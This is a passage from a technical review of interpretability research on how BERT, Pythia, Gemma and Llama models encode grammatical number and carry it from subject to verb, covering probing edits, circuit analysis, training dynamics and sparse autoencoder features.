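
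### Flipping number

Erasing grammatical number, like any ablation, may do general damage. A stricter test is to reverse the number and see whether BERT makes the opposite choice, since general damage should push accuracy towards 50% rather than zero. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) applied this test to sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", in which BERT had to choose between "is" and "are".

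They found the number directions much as Lasri and colleagues had, by training a linear probe on the subjects' vectors, removing its direction and training another. They stopped after at most eight directions, $b^{(1)}$ to $b^{(k)}$, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If $\lambda_j$ is the dot product of the vector $h$ with direction $b^{(j)}$, the edited vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j\, b^{(j)}$$

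The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases the number component, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses its sign. In the two-entry example, $\alpha = 2$ turns $(2, 1)$ into $(-0.4, -2.2)$, whose dot product with the number direction is −2 instead of 2. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results with $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the number component and makes it four times as large. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

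BERT chose the correct verb form in 91.7% of cases before Hao and Linzen edited its vectors. When they flipped grammatical number at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6% of cases. When they flipped number only in the subject's vector at that layer, BERT was still correct in 57.5% of cases, so by layer 8 other positions also held information about number that BERT used.

Applying the edit to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT any worse at predicting those words, whereas the same edit along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 53. The experiment gave similar results on 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random starting points, which suggests that training regularly produces this arrangement.

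### From the subject to the verb

In the sentence about the author whom the teachers admire, only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. For sentences like this, flipping the subject's vector alone brought accuracy close to zero at every layer from the embedding to layer 6. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Flipping the subject's vector had no effect here, either alone or together with the vector for "admires". Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads number over several positions in its middle layers when a sentence contains an extra cue.

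Hao and Linzen found their directions on subject nouns. Since verbs encode number along separate directions, the edit may have left the number information in "admires" largely intact. That may be another reason the edit failed even in the lowest layers, where number has had little chance to spread.

A similar mismatch did occur in layers 10 to 12, where flipping the noun directions had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied the edit at every position. They then trained new probes on vectors from the main verb's position and flipped the directions from those probes instead. At layer 12, making this edit at the blank alone reduced accuracy to 7.6%. By the last layer, then, information about the subject's number has moved to the verb's position, where BERT encodes it along different directions.

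Both experiments support this path, but their results differ on its timing. In sentences without an extra cue, Hao and Linzen found that BERT depended on the subject's vector until about layer 9, by which point erasure no longer mattered in Lasri and colleagues' experiment. Hao and Linzen's sentences always had a clause between subject and verb, which may delay the transfer. They also strongly reversed the number instead of erasing it. After an erasure, BERT can still use copies of the number elsewhere, but a strongly reversed vector can outweigh those copies. The layer at which a noun stops mattering therefore depends partly on the sentences and the edit used.

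The layers that matter for agreement depend on the token being edited. Editing only nouns would suggest that BERT handles agreement in its lower and middle layers, while editing only the blank would suggest the top three or four.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, flipped a single direction at the last token before the verb in six left-to-right models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. After "The key next to the cabinets", the edit cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Edits in early layers did little, and the most effective layer was 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5. Schiffman edited only the prediction position, so these results do not rule out earlier agreement processing at other positions. BERT shows the same late effect at the blank, but also an early one at the noun.

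### How far the BERT results reach

The zeros in the table are less certain than the large effects, because an erasure can fail. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues edited subject number at BERT's blank with several methods and checked the results with separately trained probes. In the last layer, the erasure method that Lasri and colleagues had used scored 0.33 on a scale where 1 means complete removal. A flipping method based on the same kind of classifier scored 1.00. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits worked better than linear ones. Erasing at the blank in these layers might therefore have left number information that a linear probe cannot detect but BERT can use. Hao and Linzen similarly acknowledge that when an edit fails, BERT may still be using a linear encoding that their method did not find.

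Erasure can also remove too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of Elazar and colleagues' study and found that, for two of three grammatical properties, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the chosen ones. Those tests removed hundreds of directions. This is a smaller worry for grammatical number, because Lasri and colleagues removed at most 70, and removing that many at random was almost harmless.

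Other kinds of grammar may behave differently. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) could control verb number in two left-to-right models through a single direction, but the same method failed for grammatical gender in French. Even within agreement, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that the pattern of effects across layers depends on whether other words separate the verb from its subject.

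BERT is also small by current standards, with 110 million parameters, and its access to the words after the gap may affect the route that number takes. If "are" is missing from "The boys are washing themselves", the last word shows that the verb is plural, and information about number can pass from the noun to the verb through any word after the gap. A left-to-right model has no access to those words when it predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues traced the path of number in one such model, Pythia-1B, down to individual heads and neurons.

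## The circuit for verb agreement in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B is a left-to-right model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP of 8,192 neurons. Yao and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 15, so layer 0 is the first transformer layer, not the embedding as it was in the BERT results.

Unlike in a standard transformer, the attention heads and MLP in each layer of Pythia run in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the output of the heads in its own layer. If a head in layer 13 copies the subject's number to the position where the verb is predicted, the first MLP that can use it is in layer 14.

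The researchers built pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differed only in the number of the subject. The second noun was singular in some pairs and plural in others. After each sentence, the researchers compared the probability of "is", "was" and "has" with that of "are", "were" and "have". The agreement gap, which is the difference in log probability between the correct and wrong forms, averaged 3.48 on 192 test sentences, so the correct forms were typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong ones.

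### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues turn the agreement gap into two scores for any set of components $C$. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears under mean ablation:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}$$

Here $G^{b}$ is the gap on the original sentences and $G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}$ is the gap after ablation. Ablating the final circuit reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%.

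Sufficiency measures how far patching the components from the other sentence of the pair moves the model towards the opposite verb form:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

$G^{s}$ is the gap when the model is given the other sentence in full, still scored for the original verb forms. It is −3.48, because the opposite forms are now more probable by the same margin. Patching only the circuit gives a gap of −2.29, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. At −2.29, the originally wrong forms are about ten times as probable as the originally right ones, so the patch reverses the model's prediction in most cases.

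"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here because the rest of the model still runs on the original sentence and supplies everything except the subject's number. A high score shows that the circuit can control the choice between "is" and "are", but not that it could produce a verb by itself.

### Choosing the parts

The researchers tested every head at the prediction position to find those that carry grammatical number, and ranked each by the lower of its two scores. Head 7 of layer 13 scored 67%, head 2 of layer 15 scored 14%, and no other head reached 7%.

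There are too many neurons to test each one like this, so the researchers estimated their importance with a method called RelP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had used it to find a circuit of about 100 neurons that controls agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron's score is its activation $v$ multiplied by the rate at which the agreement gap $m$ changes with that activation, averaged over sentences:

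$$\mathrm{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[v \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right]$$

The method computes this rate in a simplified copy of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as linear around the current input. For example, a hypothetical neuron with an activation of 3 that adds 0.1 to the gap per unit of activation would score 0.3. In Pythia-1B, the highest scores were 0.69 at the prediction position, 0.40 at the subject and 0.24 at the preposition. No neuron scored above 0.04 at either occurrence of "the".

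Yao and colleagues combined high-scoring neurons with a few picked by hand after other analyses. They then dropped the three of these 21 candidates whose removal mattered least. They acknowledge that the process involved several judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist. The manual steps probably had little influence on which neurons were chosen, since all 18 rank among the top 35 under both RelP and another scoring method.

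### From the subject to the verb

Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject's position. Layers 1, 5, 8 and 12 contain one each, and layers 9, 10 and 11 contain two each. The researchers measured these neurons' activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, each placed after "The". The neuron in layer 5 averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on verbs, adjectives and other words. The other nine averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns and close to zero on everything else. At least in this circuit, then, the neurons activate on plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words with no number.

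The researchers call these neurons amplifiers because they add to a plural signal that is already detectable in layer 1. Attention plays almost no part at this stage. Ablating what the heads at the subject's position copy from that same position reduced the gap only from 3.48 to 3.43.

Head 7 of layer 13 then carries number to the prediction position. Patching only its link to the subject gave a sufficiency of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for its link to the preposition "near". Its links to "the" and to the second noun contributed almost nothing. "Near" has no number of its own, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's number there. Lasri and colleagues showed that BERT also passed some number information through intermediate words.

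The other eight neurons act at the prediction position, four in layer 14 and four in layer 15. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". A second neuron and a weaker third respond to singular subjects and have the opposite effect on these scores.

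The remaining five neurons reduce the model's preference for the correct form. Ablating any one of them widens the gap by about 3% to 7%, and ablating all five widens it by 25%. They include all four of the circuit's neurons in layer 15. The last layers therefore contain neurons with opposing effects, and an experiment that removes a whole layer can measure only their net effect.

The circuit uses very few components, but they are spread over ten of the model's 16 layers. Only the carrying step depends mainly on one layer. The ten plural detectors span most of the model's depth, although seven of them are in layers 9 to 12, just below the head that reads their output.

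The head also accounts for most of the circuit's scores. Alone, it has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and adding all 18 neurons raises these to 78% and 83%. The neurons contribute more than this increase, because much of the effect of the ten at the subject passes through the head and is already counted in its score.

The researchers also tested the neurons outside the circuit. They kept the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of all the other neurons, about 115,000, at the subject in layers 1 to 12 and at the prediction position in layers 14 and 15. They took the replacements from other sentences chosen at random. The gap was 3.54 when those sentences had a subject of the opposite number and 3.68 when the number was the same. With the circuit intact, the model's choice of verb form was therefore nearly independent of the number information in the other neurons.

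### One direction inside the head

At the prediction position, head 7 of layer 13 computes a vector of 256 numbers, which a final matrix converts into the head's contribution to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find out how much of this vector represents grammatical number. DAS looks for a direction $v$ such that swapping only the component along $v$ between two runs of the model changes the output as intended, here from one verb form to the other.

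They then ablated that one direction. If $x$ is the head's vector on a given sentence and $\bar{x}$ is its average over many sentences, the edited vector is

$$x' = x + \left(\langle \bar{x}, v\rangle - \langle x, v\rangle\right) v$$

The angle brackets stand for dot products. The operation works like the erasure in BERT, except that it sets the component along $v$ to its average instead of zero.

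| Part of the head's vector | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The learned direction alone | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

A single direction therefore has about the same effect on agreement as the whole head, and the rest of the vector contributes almost nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One direction can therefore have a slightly larger effect than the vector that contains it if the rest of the vector has a negative effect. The sufficiency scores here fit well, since the direction's 71.5 and the remainder's −3.3 add up to the whole vector's 68.2.

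A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect, and the usual training objective for DAS rewards such directions. In the final state of 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole state. Here the excess is only about four percentage points. The near-zero result for the other 255 dimensions roughly follows from the other two rows, so it isn't independent evidence for a one-dimensional channel.

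A more serious problem, described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), is that a learned direction can produce the desired output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This probably doesn't explain most of the effect here, because patching the whole head, which involves no learned direction, works almost as well. But Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that comparing effect sizes cannot show whether the learned direction is the one the model uses. Some support comes from *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), which found that a head in another model, Google's Gemma 2B, also writes the subject's number along a single direction.

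### What lies outside the circuit

The earliest of the ten plural detectors is in layer 1, and it already separates plural from singular nouns, so something before it must make the difference available. Yao and colleagues suspect the layer-0 MLP. If so, their circuit only moves the number feature.

Pythia's design makes this plausible. Because the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) therefore treats the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The first MLP could learn to produce a shared plural feature from the separate embeddings of "guards", "doctors" and "keys".

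Ablation cannot confirm that later layers take the subject's number from the first MLP, because the damage isn't specific to number. Mean-ablating the layer-0 MLP at the subject's position raised the loss on the correct verb from 4.05 to 4.86, but the loss on sentences from Wikipedia rose by almost the same amount. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that removing the first MLP of GPT-2 small reversed the model's preference in a task about choosing the right person's name, which doesn't involve plurals. A more specific test would be to patch the first MLP's output from "guards" into the sentence with "guard" while leaving the embedding alone. If the verb changed, later layers would be taking number from that MLP and not only from the embedding.

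The same ablation in layer 5 left the loss essentially unchanged, at 4.03, although that layer contains one of the strongest plural detectors. Other neurons may compensate for the removed MLP, or the loss may be a poor measure of grammatical number. Either way, the loss alone would not have indicated that this MLP has a role in agreement.

Yao and colleagues say their circuit is incomplete. It leaves out other components that carry number, including head 2 of layer 15 and neurons at the preposition. A larger circuit of 1,024 neurons plus the main heads reached a necessity of 98% and a sufficiency of 99%. The 18 neurons and one head thus account for most of the effect, and many other components each contribute a little of the rest.

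### Other sentences

The researchers selected the circuit using sentences with a preposition, then tested it on sentences with other structures and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They hand-wrote a counterpart with the opposite grammatical number for each Wikipedia sentence.

| Sentences | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a preposition | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
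| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The walls of the nave | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit did about as well on most of these as on the original sentences. It also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency), 36 new verb pairs (85%), an opening phrase such as "At the office" (85%) and a longer phrase before the verb (88%).

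The lowest scores in the table are for sentences without a second noun. After "The guard", the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position, so it doesn't need to carry number from an earlier word. Patching circuit activations from these short sentences into longer ones also worked poorly, with a sufficiency of only 53% to 59%, whereas activations from longer sentences worked well in the short ones (85% to 93%).

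The clearest failure came from adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The intact model handled these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70. But patching the circuit lowered the gap only to 0.56, a sufficiency of 42%, so on average the model still preferred the original form. The researchers suggest that the neurons in layers 14 and 15 may work only when the prediction comes directly after a noun phrase. Another head might also carry number when the last word is an adverb, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, changing the last word before the verb changed which components controlled agreement, even though the subject and the verb forms being compared stayed the same.

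The tests are also narrow because every subject noun in the templates and the WikiText examples forms its plural with "-s". Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their own agreement pairs similarly cannot separate grammatical number from a feature of the plural form. Agreement tests with "children", "people" or "sheep" would help settle whether the circuit tracks number or the noun's ending.

### How the circuit changed during training

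Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, which ran for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by about step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through. Yao and colleagues found that the mechanism kept changing long after that.

For each saved copy, they counted how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach 50% control over the verb. They also scored every attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

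| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Layer 15, head 7 (%) | 49.4 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Layer 15, head 2 (%) | 30.7 | 24.2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Layer 13, head 7 (%) | under 3.5 | 11.5 | 21.6 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 67.1 |

Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important, and its importance kept growing until the end of training. The number of neurons in the circuit fell sharply between steps 2,000 and 8,000, so most of the shrinkage came before the main route moved from layer 15 to layer 13. The count later rose from 21 to 41 between steps 18,000 and 50,000.

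This count covers only neurons at the subject's position, so it could fall because the computation moved to other positions. But a comparison that pools neurons from several positions also suggests that the computation became concentrated in fewer neurons. The researchers measured how much 1,024 neurons add to the scores of the heads alone. The top 16 neurons provided 12% of the added necessity at step 2,000 and 52% by the end of training.

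To see whether the neurons changed route along with the heads, the researchers patched each neuron twice, once normally and once with a particular head held at its original activation:

$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\ \mathrm{block}\ h)$$

If patching a neuron had a sufficiency of 5%, for example, and blocking the layer-13 head reduced this to 1%, four of the five percentage points would pass through that head. Neurons above the heads were given a matching test in the other direction. During training, most of the important neurons gradually moved from the layer-15 route to the layer-13 route, and partway through, many of those below layer 13 used both.

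The move also changed which components could determine the verb form. Layer 15 is the last layer and its MLP runs in parallel with its heads, so no neuron can process those heads' output. Early in training, the main heads had to promote the correct verb form directly. Once information about grammatical number arrived in layer 13, the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 could use it. The RelP scores fit this account. The highest score at the prediction position grew from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training. Yao and colleagues do not establish why training leads to the later arrangement.

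In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models of different sizes. In Pythia-160M, they found that heads can lose a role and others take it over without any drop in performance. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they saw no clear trend in circuit size during training. The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, so the circuit size they measured would stay the same even if the important neurons within an MLP dropped from 50 to two.

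### Ten runs of a smaller model

A single model cannot show whether this head was likely to form in layer 13 or did so by chance in that training run. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on ten versions of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers numbered 0 to 23. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine of these versions for *PolyPythias* (2025), each with a different random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training text is shuffled and divided into batches, while the text itself and the other settings stay the same.

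In the table, L22 H11 means head 11 of layer 22, and the percentage is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency. The neuron counts use the same 50% threshold as before.

| Seed | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L22 H11 (69.9%) | L22 H11 (65.2%) | 766 | 12 |
| 1 | L19 H15 (89.9%) | L19 H15 (80.7%) | 462 | 6 |
| 2 | L23 H10 (49.4%) | L21 H9 (33.9%) | 345 | 48 |
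| 3 | L23 H11 (55.6%) | L23 H0 (52.5%) | 491 | 30 |
| 4 | L17 H8 (93.7%) | L22 H6 (71.3%) | 446 | 255 |
| 5 | L20 H15 (80.4%) | L20 H15 (87.6%) | 477 | 29 |
| 6 | L21 H6 (42.1%) | L22 H4 (56.2%) | 569 | 8 |
| 7 | L17 H3 (68.6%) | L17 H3 (50.9%) | 473 | 14 |
| 8 | L22 H7 (85.0%) | L16 H13 (48.6%) | 467 | 14 |
| 9 | L23 H1 (58.6%) | L16 H14 (32.4%) | 472 | 58 |

Each of the ten runs ended with a different leading head. The head numbers mean little, because heads within a layer start out interchangeable, but the layers also varied, from 16 to 23. On average the leading head is 83% of the way up the stack, close to the 81% for layer 13 in Pythia-1B. Training seems to put the leading head in the upper third of the model without favouring any one layer. The researchers tested only heads at the prediction position, so these results don't show where other heads copy grammatical number to words such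 as the preposition.

Reliance on a single head also varies between runs. At the end of training, the leading head scored 88% in seed 5 but only 32% in seed 9. Seeds 2 and 9, which had the weakest leading heads, also needed more neurons than any other run except seed 4, so their circuits were more spread out at both stages.

The change of route was less regular than the Pythia-1B results alone suggest. In four runs, the most important head was the same at step 2,000 and at the end of training. In three runs it was replaced by a head in an earlier layer, in two by a head in a later layer, and in one by another head in the same layer. But the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end in every run.

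Every run also ended with fewer subject neurons than it had at step 2,000, although seed 4 still needed 255. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers, because their training loss suddenly spiked and they ended with unusually low scores on several benchmarks. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons jumped when the loss spiked. Seed 3 could still do agreement throughout its spike at about step 83,000. Its circuit then shrank again, but to an entirely different set of neurons from the one it had used at step 50,000. Seed 4 lost much of its agreement ability at about step 123,000. It relearned agreement in the remaining 20,000 steps, but training ended before its circuit had shrunk again.

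## Plural features in other models, languages and constructions

Most of the detail about left-to-right models so far comes from the Pythia family, whose members share a design and a training text. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) begin with Pythia-70M, a small member of the family with six layers numbered 0 to 5, then look for the same kind of plural marking in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

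They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vector as a weighted sum of a few dozen entries from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these entries features and hope each one stands for something recognisable, such as "plural noun".

### From noun to verb in six layers

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained separate autoencoders on what each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream, and others on the embedding and unembedding tables. An autoencoder trained on one layer's contribution can show which layer a signal came from, whereas a probe usually reads the sum of all contributions so far and so can't.

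The researchers compared pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and kept the features whose values hardly overlapped between the two versions. They then patched these features one at a time. For example, they gave a feature on "dogs" the value it has on "dog" and measured how far the model's preference moved towards singular verbs, across 367 pairs of verb forms. Like Yao and colleagues' sufficiency score, the resulting strength is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it gave the model the same preference on the plural sentence as on the singular one.

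The plural signal starts in the embedding, where feature 1173 had a strong effect in all four kinds of sentence tested. The MLP in layer 0 then adds more plural features. Patching one of these, feature 134, strongly shifted the choice of verb even though the embedding stayed the same. Yao and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that later layers of Pythia-1B take the subject's number from the first MLP. In this smaller related model, later layers get at least some of that information from the first MLP.

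Grammatical number reaches the last word before the verb by two routes. On the direct route, attention in layer 5 copies it from the subject. When the researchers set feature 134 on a plural subject to its singular value, a layer-5 feature that promotes plural verbs moved 75% of the way to its own singular value. One attention head accounted for 56% of the link between the two features.

The indirect route goes through the word right after the subject, such as "that" or "in". Attention in layer 2 writes one feature there after singular subjects and a different one after plural subjects. These features control feature 429, a layer-4 feature at the last word that also promotes plural verbs. The singular feature suppresses feature 429, so a plural subject increases feature 429's activation partly by suppressing the singular feature. BERT and Pythia-1B also pass some number information through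 words between subject and verb.

Neither route is necessary when the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The man that the dog", where the next verb agrees with "dog". For these sentences, the model used some layer-4 MLP features that it did not use for the others.

The indirect route also causes mistakes. After a plural subject, feature 429 is high on every word of the following clause, not only where the main verb should come. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature still reflects "boys" and favours a plural verb. Removing the feature at "mother" made the model prefer singular verbs more strongly.

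Some of the researchers' other results show how easily this kind of analysis can go wrong. Another layer-4 feature, 961, strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". But its value there normally depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural, so the model doesn't use it to make the main verb agree with "man". The autoencoders also rebuilt the vectors of an untrained copy of Pythia-70M about as well as those of the trained model, so accurate rebuilding isn't evidence that the features are meaningful.

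The method also did not explain how a head finds the subject. When the researchers removed features one by one from the query vector of an important head, 11% of the removals weakened the head's effect by more than half, compared with 12% when they removed random directions.

### Plural as the marked form

Nearly all the noun features that affected the verb were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. At the model's output, the most important feature in the unembedding table promotes singular verbs by default, and a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing that feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as unmarked. Linguists have long described number in human languages in a similar way, and English spelling mostly follows the same pattern, since "dogs" is "dog" with an added "s".

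They also found that removing a plural feature from a plural noun changed the verb more than adding it to a singular noun did. The table shows this for the leading embedding feature in each model. In each cell, the first figure is the strength of removing the feature and the second is the strength of adding it.

| Model | The man in the park | The man that the dog sees | The man that the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
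| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

The first finding held up well in the larger models. Of all the embedding features in Gemma and Llama, only one, in Llama, was higher on singular nouns. Tests on a set of longer sentences had also found some singular features in Pythia-70M. The second finding held in Gemma but not in Llama, where adding the leading plural feature had the larger effect in all three kinds of sentence.

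One possible reason is that Pythia-70M spreads its plural mark over up to eight embedding features, so adding one to a singular noun may not be enough to overcome the default. Llama relies mostly on a single feature, so adding that one may be enough. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has one dominant feature.

The autoencoder may also exaggerate the imbalance. It can use only a few features per vector, and leaving the more common singular unmarked would save one. But Yao and colleagues used no autoencoder, and their ten plural-detecting neurons in Pythia-1B also stayed near zero on singular nouns. The autoencoder is therefore less likely to be the only cause of the pattern.

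The plural features in Pythia-70M respond to different kinds of noun. Feature 1173 activates most strongly on objects such as "lamps" and "tables", while another activates most strongly on people and organisations, including "men", "women" and "people", which don't end in "-s". All the subjects in Yao and colleagues' templates ended in "-s", which left open whether their circuit tracked number or spelling. In Pythia-70M, at least one feature that affects agreement isn't tied to that ending.

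For Gemma and Llama, these results cover only the embedding. They show that the models have a plural mark before layer 0, but not which later layers use it.

### Noun neurons and verb neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B using sentences from the same set of templates. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, which together have more than 450,000 MLP neurons at each position. When the researchers kept about 200 neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they ablated those 200 instead, the model lost nearly all of that preference. Both tests involved only MLP neurons, so they don't identify the attention heads that carry grammatical number.

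The researchers then listed the highest-scoring neurons at each position in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". A neuron's score depends on both how much its activation changes when the subject switches between singular and plural and how much that activation influences the verb. The table gives two examples for each position.

| Position | Neuron | Score | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
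| secretaries | Layer 19, neuron 12056 | 0.151 | Plural subjects such as "they" (negatively) |
| secretaries | Layer 17, neuron 4140 | 0.112 | Plural nouns in several languages |
| near | Layer 15, neuron 14016 | 0.056 | Adjectives and some other words |
| near | Layer 17, neuron 4140 | 0.039 | Plural nouns in several languages |
| cars | Layer 30, neuron 11158 | 0.516 | English "it"; Russian nouns and pronouns (negatively) |
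| cars | Layer 29, neuron 10537 | 0.357 | The position before a form of "be" |

Neuron 4140 activates on varied English plurals, including "EVs" and "ADCs", and on Russian plural forms. It also has an effect at "near", so information about the subject's number reaches the preposition, as in Pythia-1B.

The listed neurons at the noun are in layers 12 to 25, and those at the preposition are in layers 15 to 19. The strongest ones at "cars" are in layers 29 to 31. This order resembles the one in Pythia-1B, where noun number is handled in lower layers and the choice of verb near the top.

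The timing may differ between Llama and Pythia-1B, though. In Llama, a few weaker neurons at "cars" are in layers 18 and 19. The word "cars" is the same in both versions of the sentence, so these neurons can have a score only if information about the subject's number has already reached it. Some number information therefore reaches the last word a little past the middle of the stack, about ten layers before the neurons that affect the verb most. In Pythia-1B, the main head moves this information to the last word in layer 13 of 16, just below the neurons that use it.

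Many of the other high-scoring neurons have no obvious connection with number. According to an automatically generated description, one in layer 31 with a score of 0.204 activates on full stops. Even neuron 11158, which has the highest score, responds to a mixture of English and Russian words that doesn't fit the description "singular verb" well. Its label as a verb-number neuron depends on where it acts and how it affects the prediction.

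Arora and colleagues also found that the apparent concentration depends on which units are scored. Using the same model, sentences and scoring method, they scored both neurons and the entries of the vector that each MLP writes to the residual stream. The top-ranked neurons were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth, while the top-ranked entries were heavily concentrated in the last two layers. Circuits built from these entries also had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons to work equally well, so neurons give the more compact description.

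### Shared heads across languages

Llama's neuron 4140 is one sign that models reuse number components across languages. Another is that Pythia-70M's main feature for plural verbs raises the scores of French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno" as well as English "are" and "have".

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads across 29 languages in six models from five families. In 24 of the languages, the verb forms tested change with the subject. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish verbs don't change, and English verbs change only in the third person singular.

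Their prompts look like entries in a grammar book, for example "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. The researchers patched one head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how much this restored the preference for the matching verb form. This produced a grid for each language in each model, with one score per head. To compare two languages, they correlated the absolute values of the scores in their grids. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern of important heads, and 0 means no relation.

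Among the conjugating languages, the average correlation was 0.59, which makes entirely separate mechanisms for each language unlikely. But the standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had little in common. Changing only number, from "he" to "they" or back, gave averages of 0.54 and 0.56, while changing "I" to "you" (singular) gave 0.69, so the sharing is somewhat weaker for number than for some contrasts of person.

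The four languages without conjugation have no second verb form to compare, so Gidi and colleagues measured only the increase in the correct form's score. By this measure, conjugating languages resembled one another more than they resembled the other four. English fell in between. In all six models, it was closer to the conjugating languages when the verb needed its "-s", though only slightly in Mistral-7B and Llama 2.

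The important heads also directed more attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, about 29% compared with 18% in the others. The researchers report that when a head is important in two languages, its attention patterns in both are very similar, averaging about 0.93. That figure is less informative than it seems because they divided attention into only three parts (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and the last part takes most of it. Even the average patterns of conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

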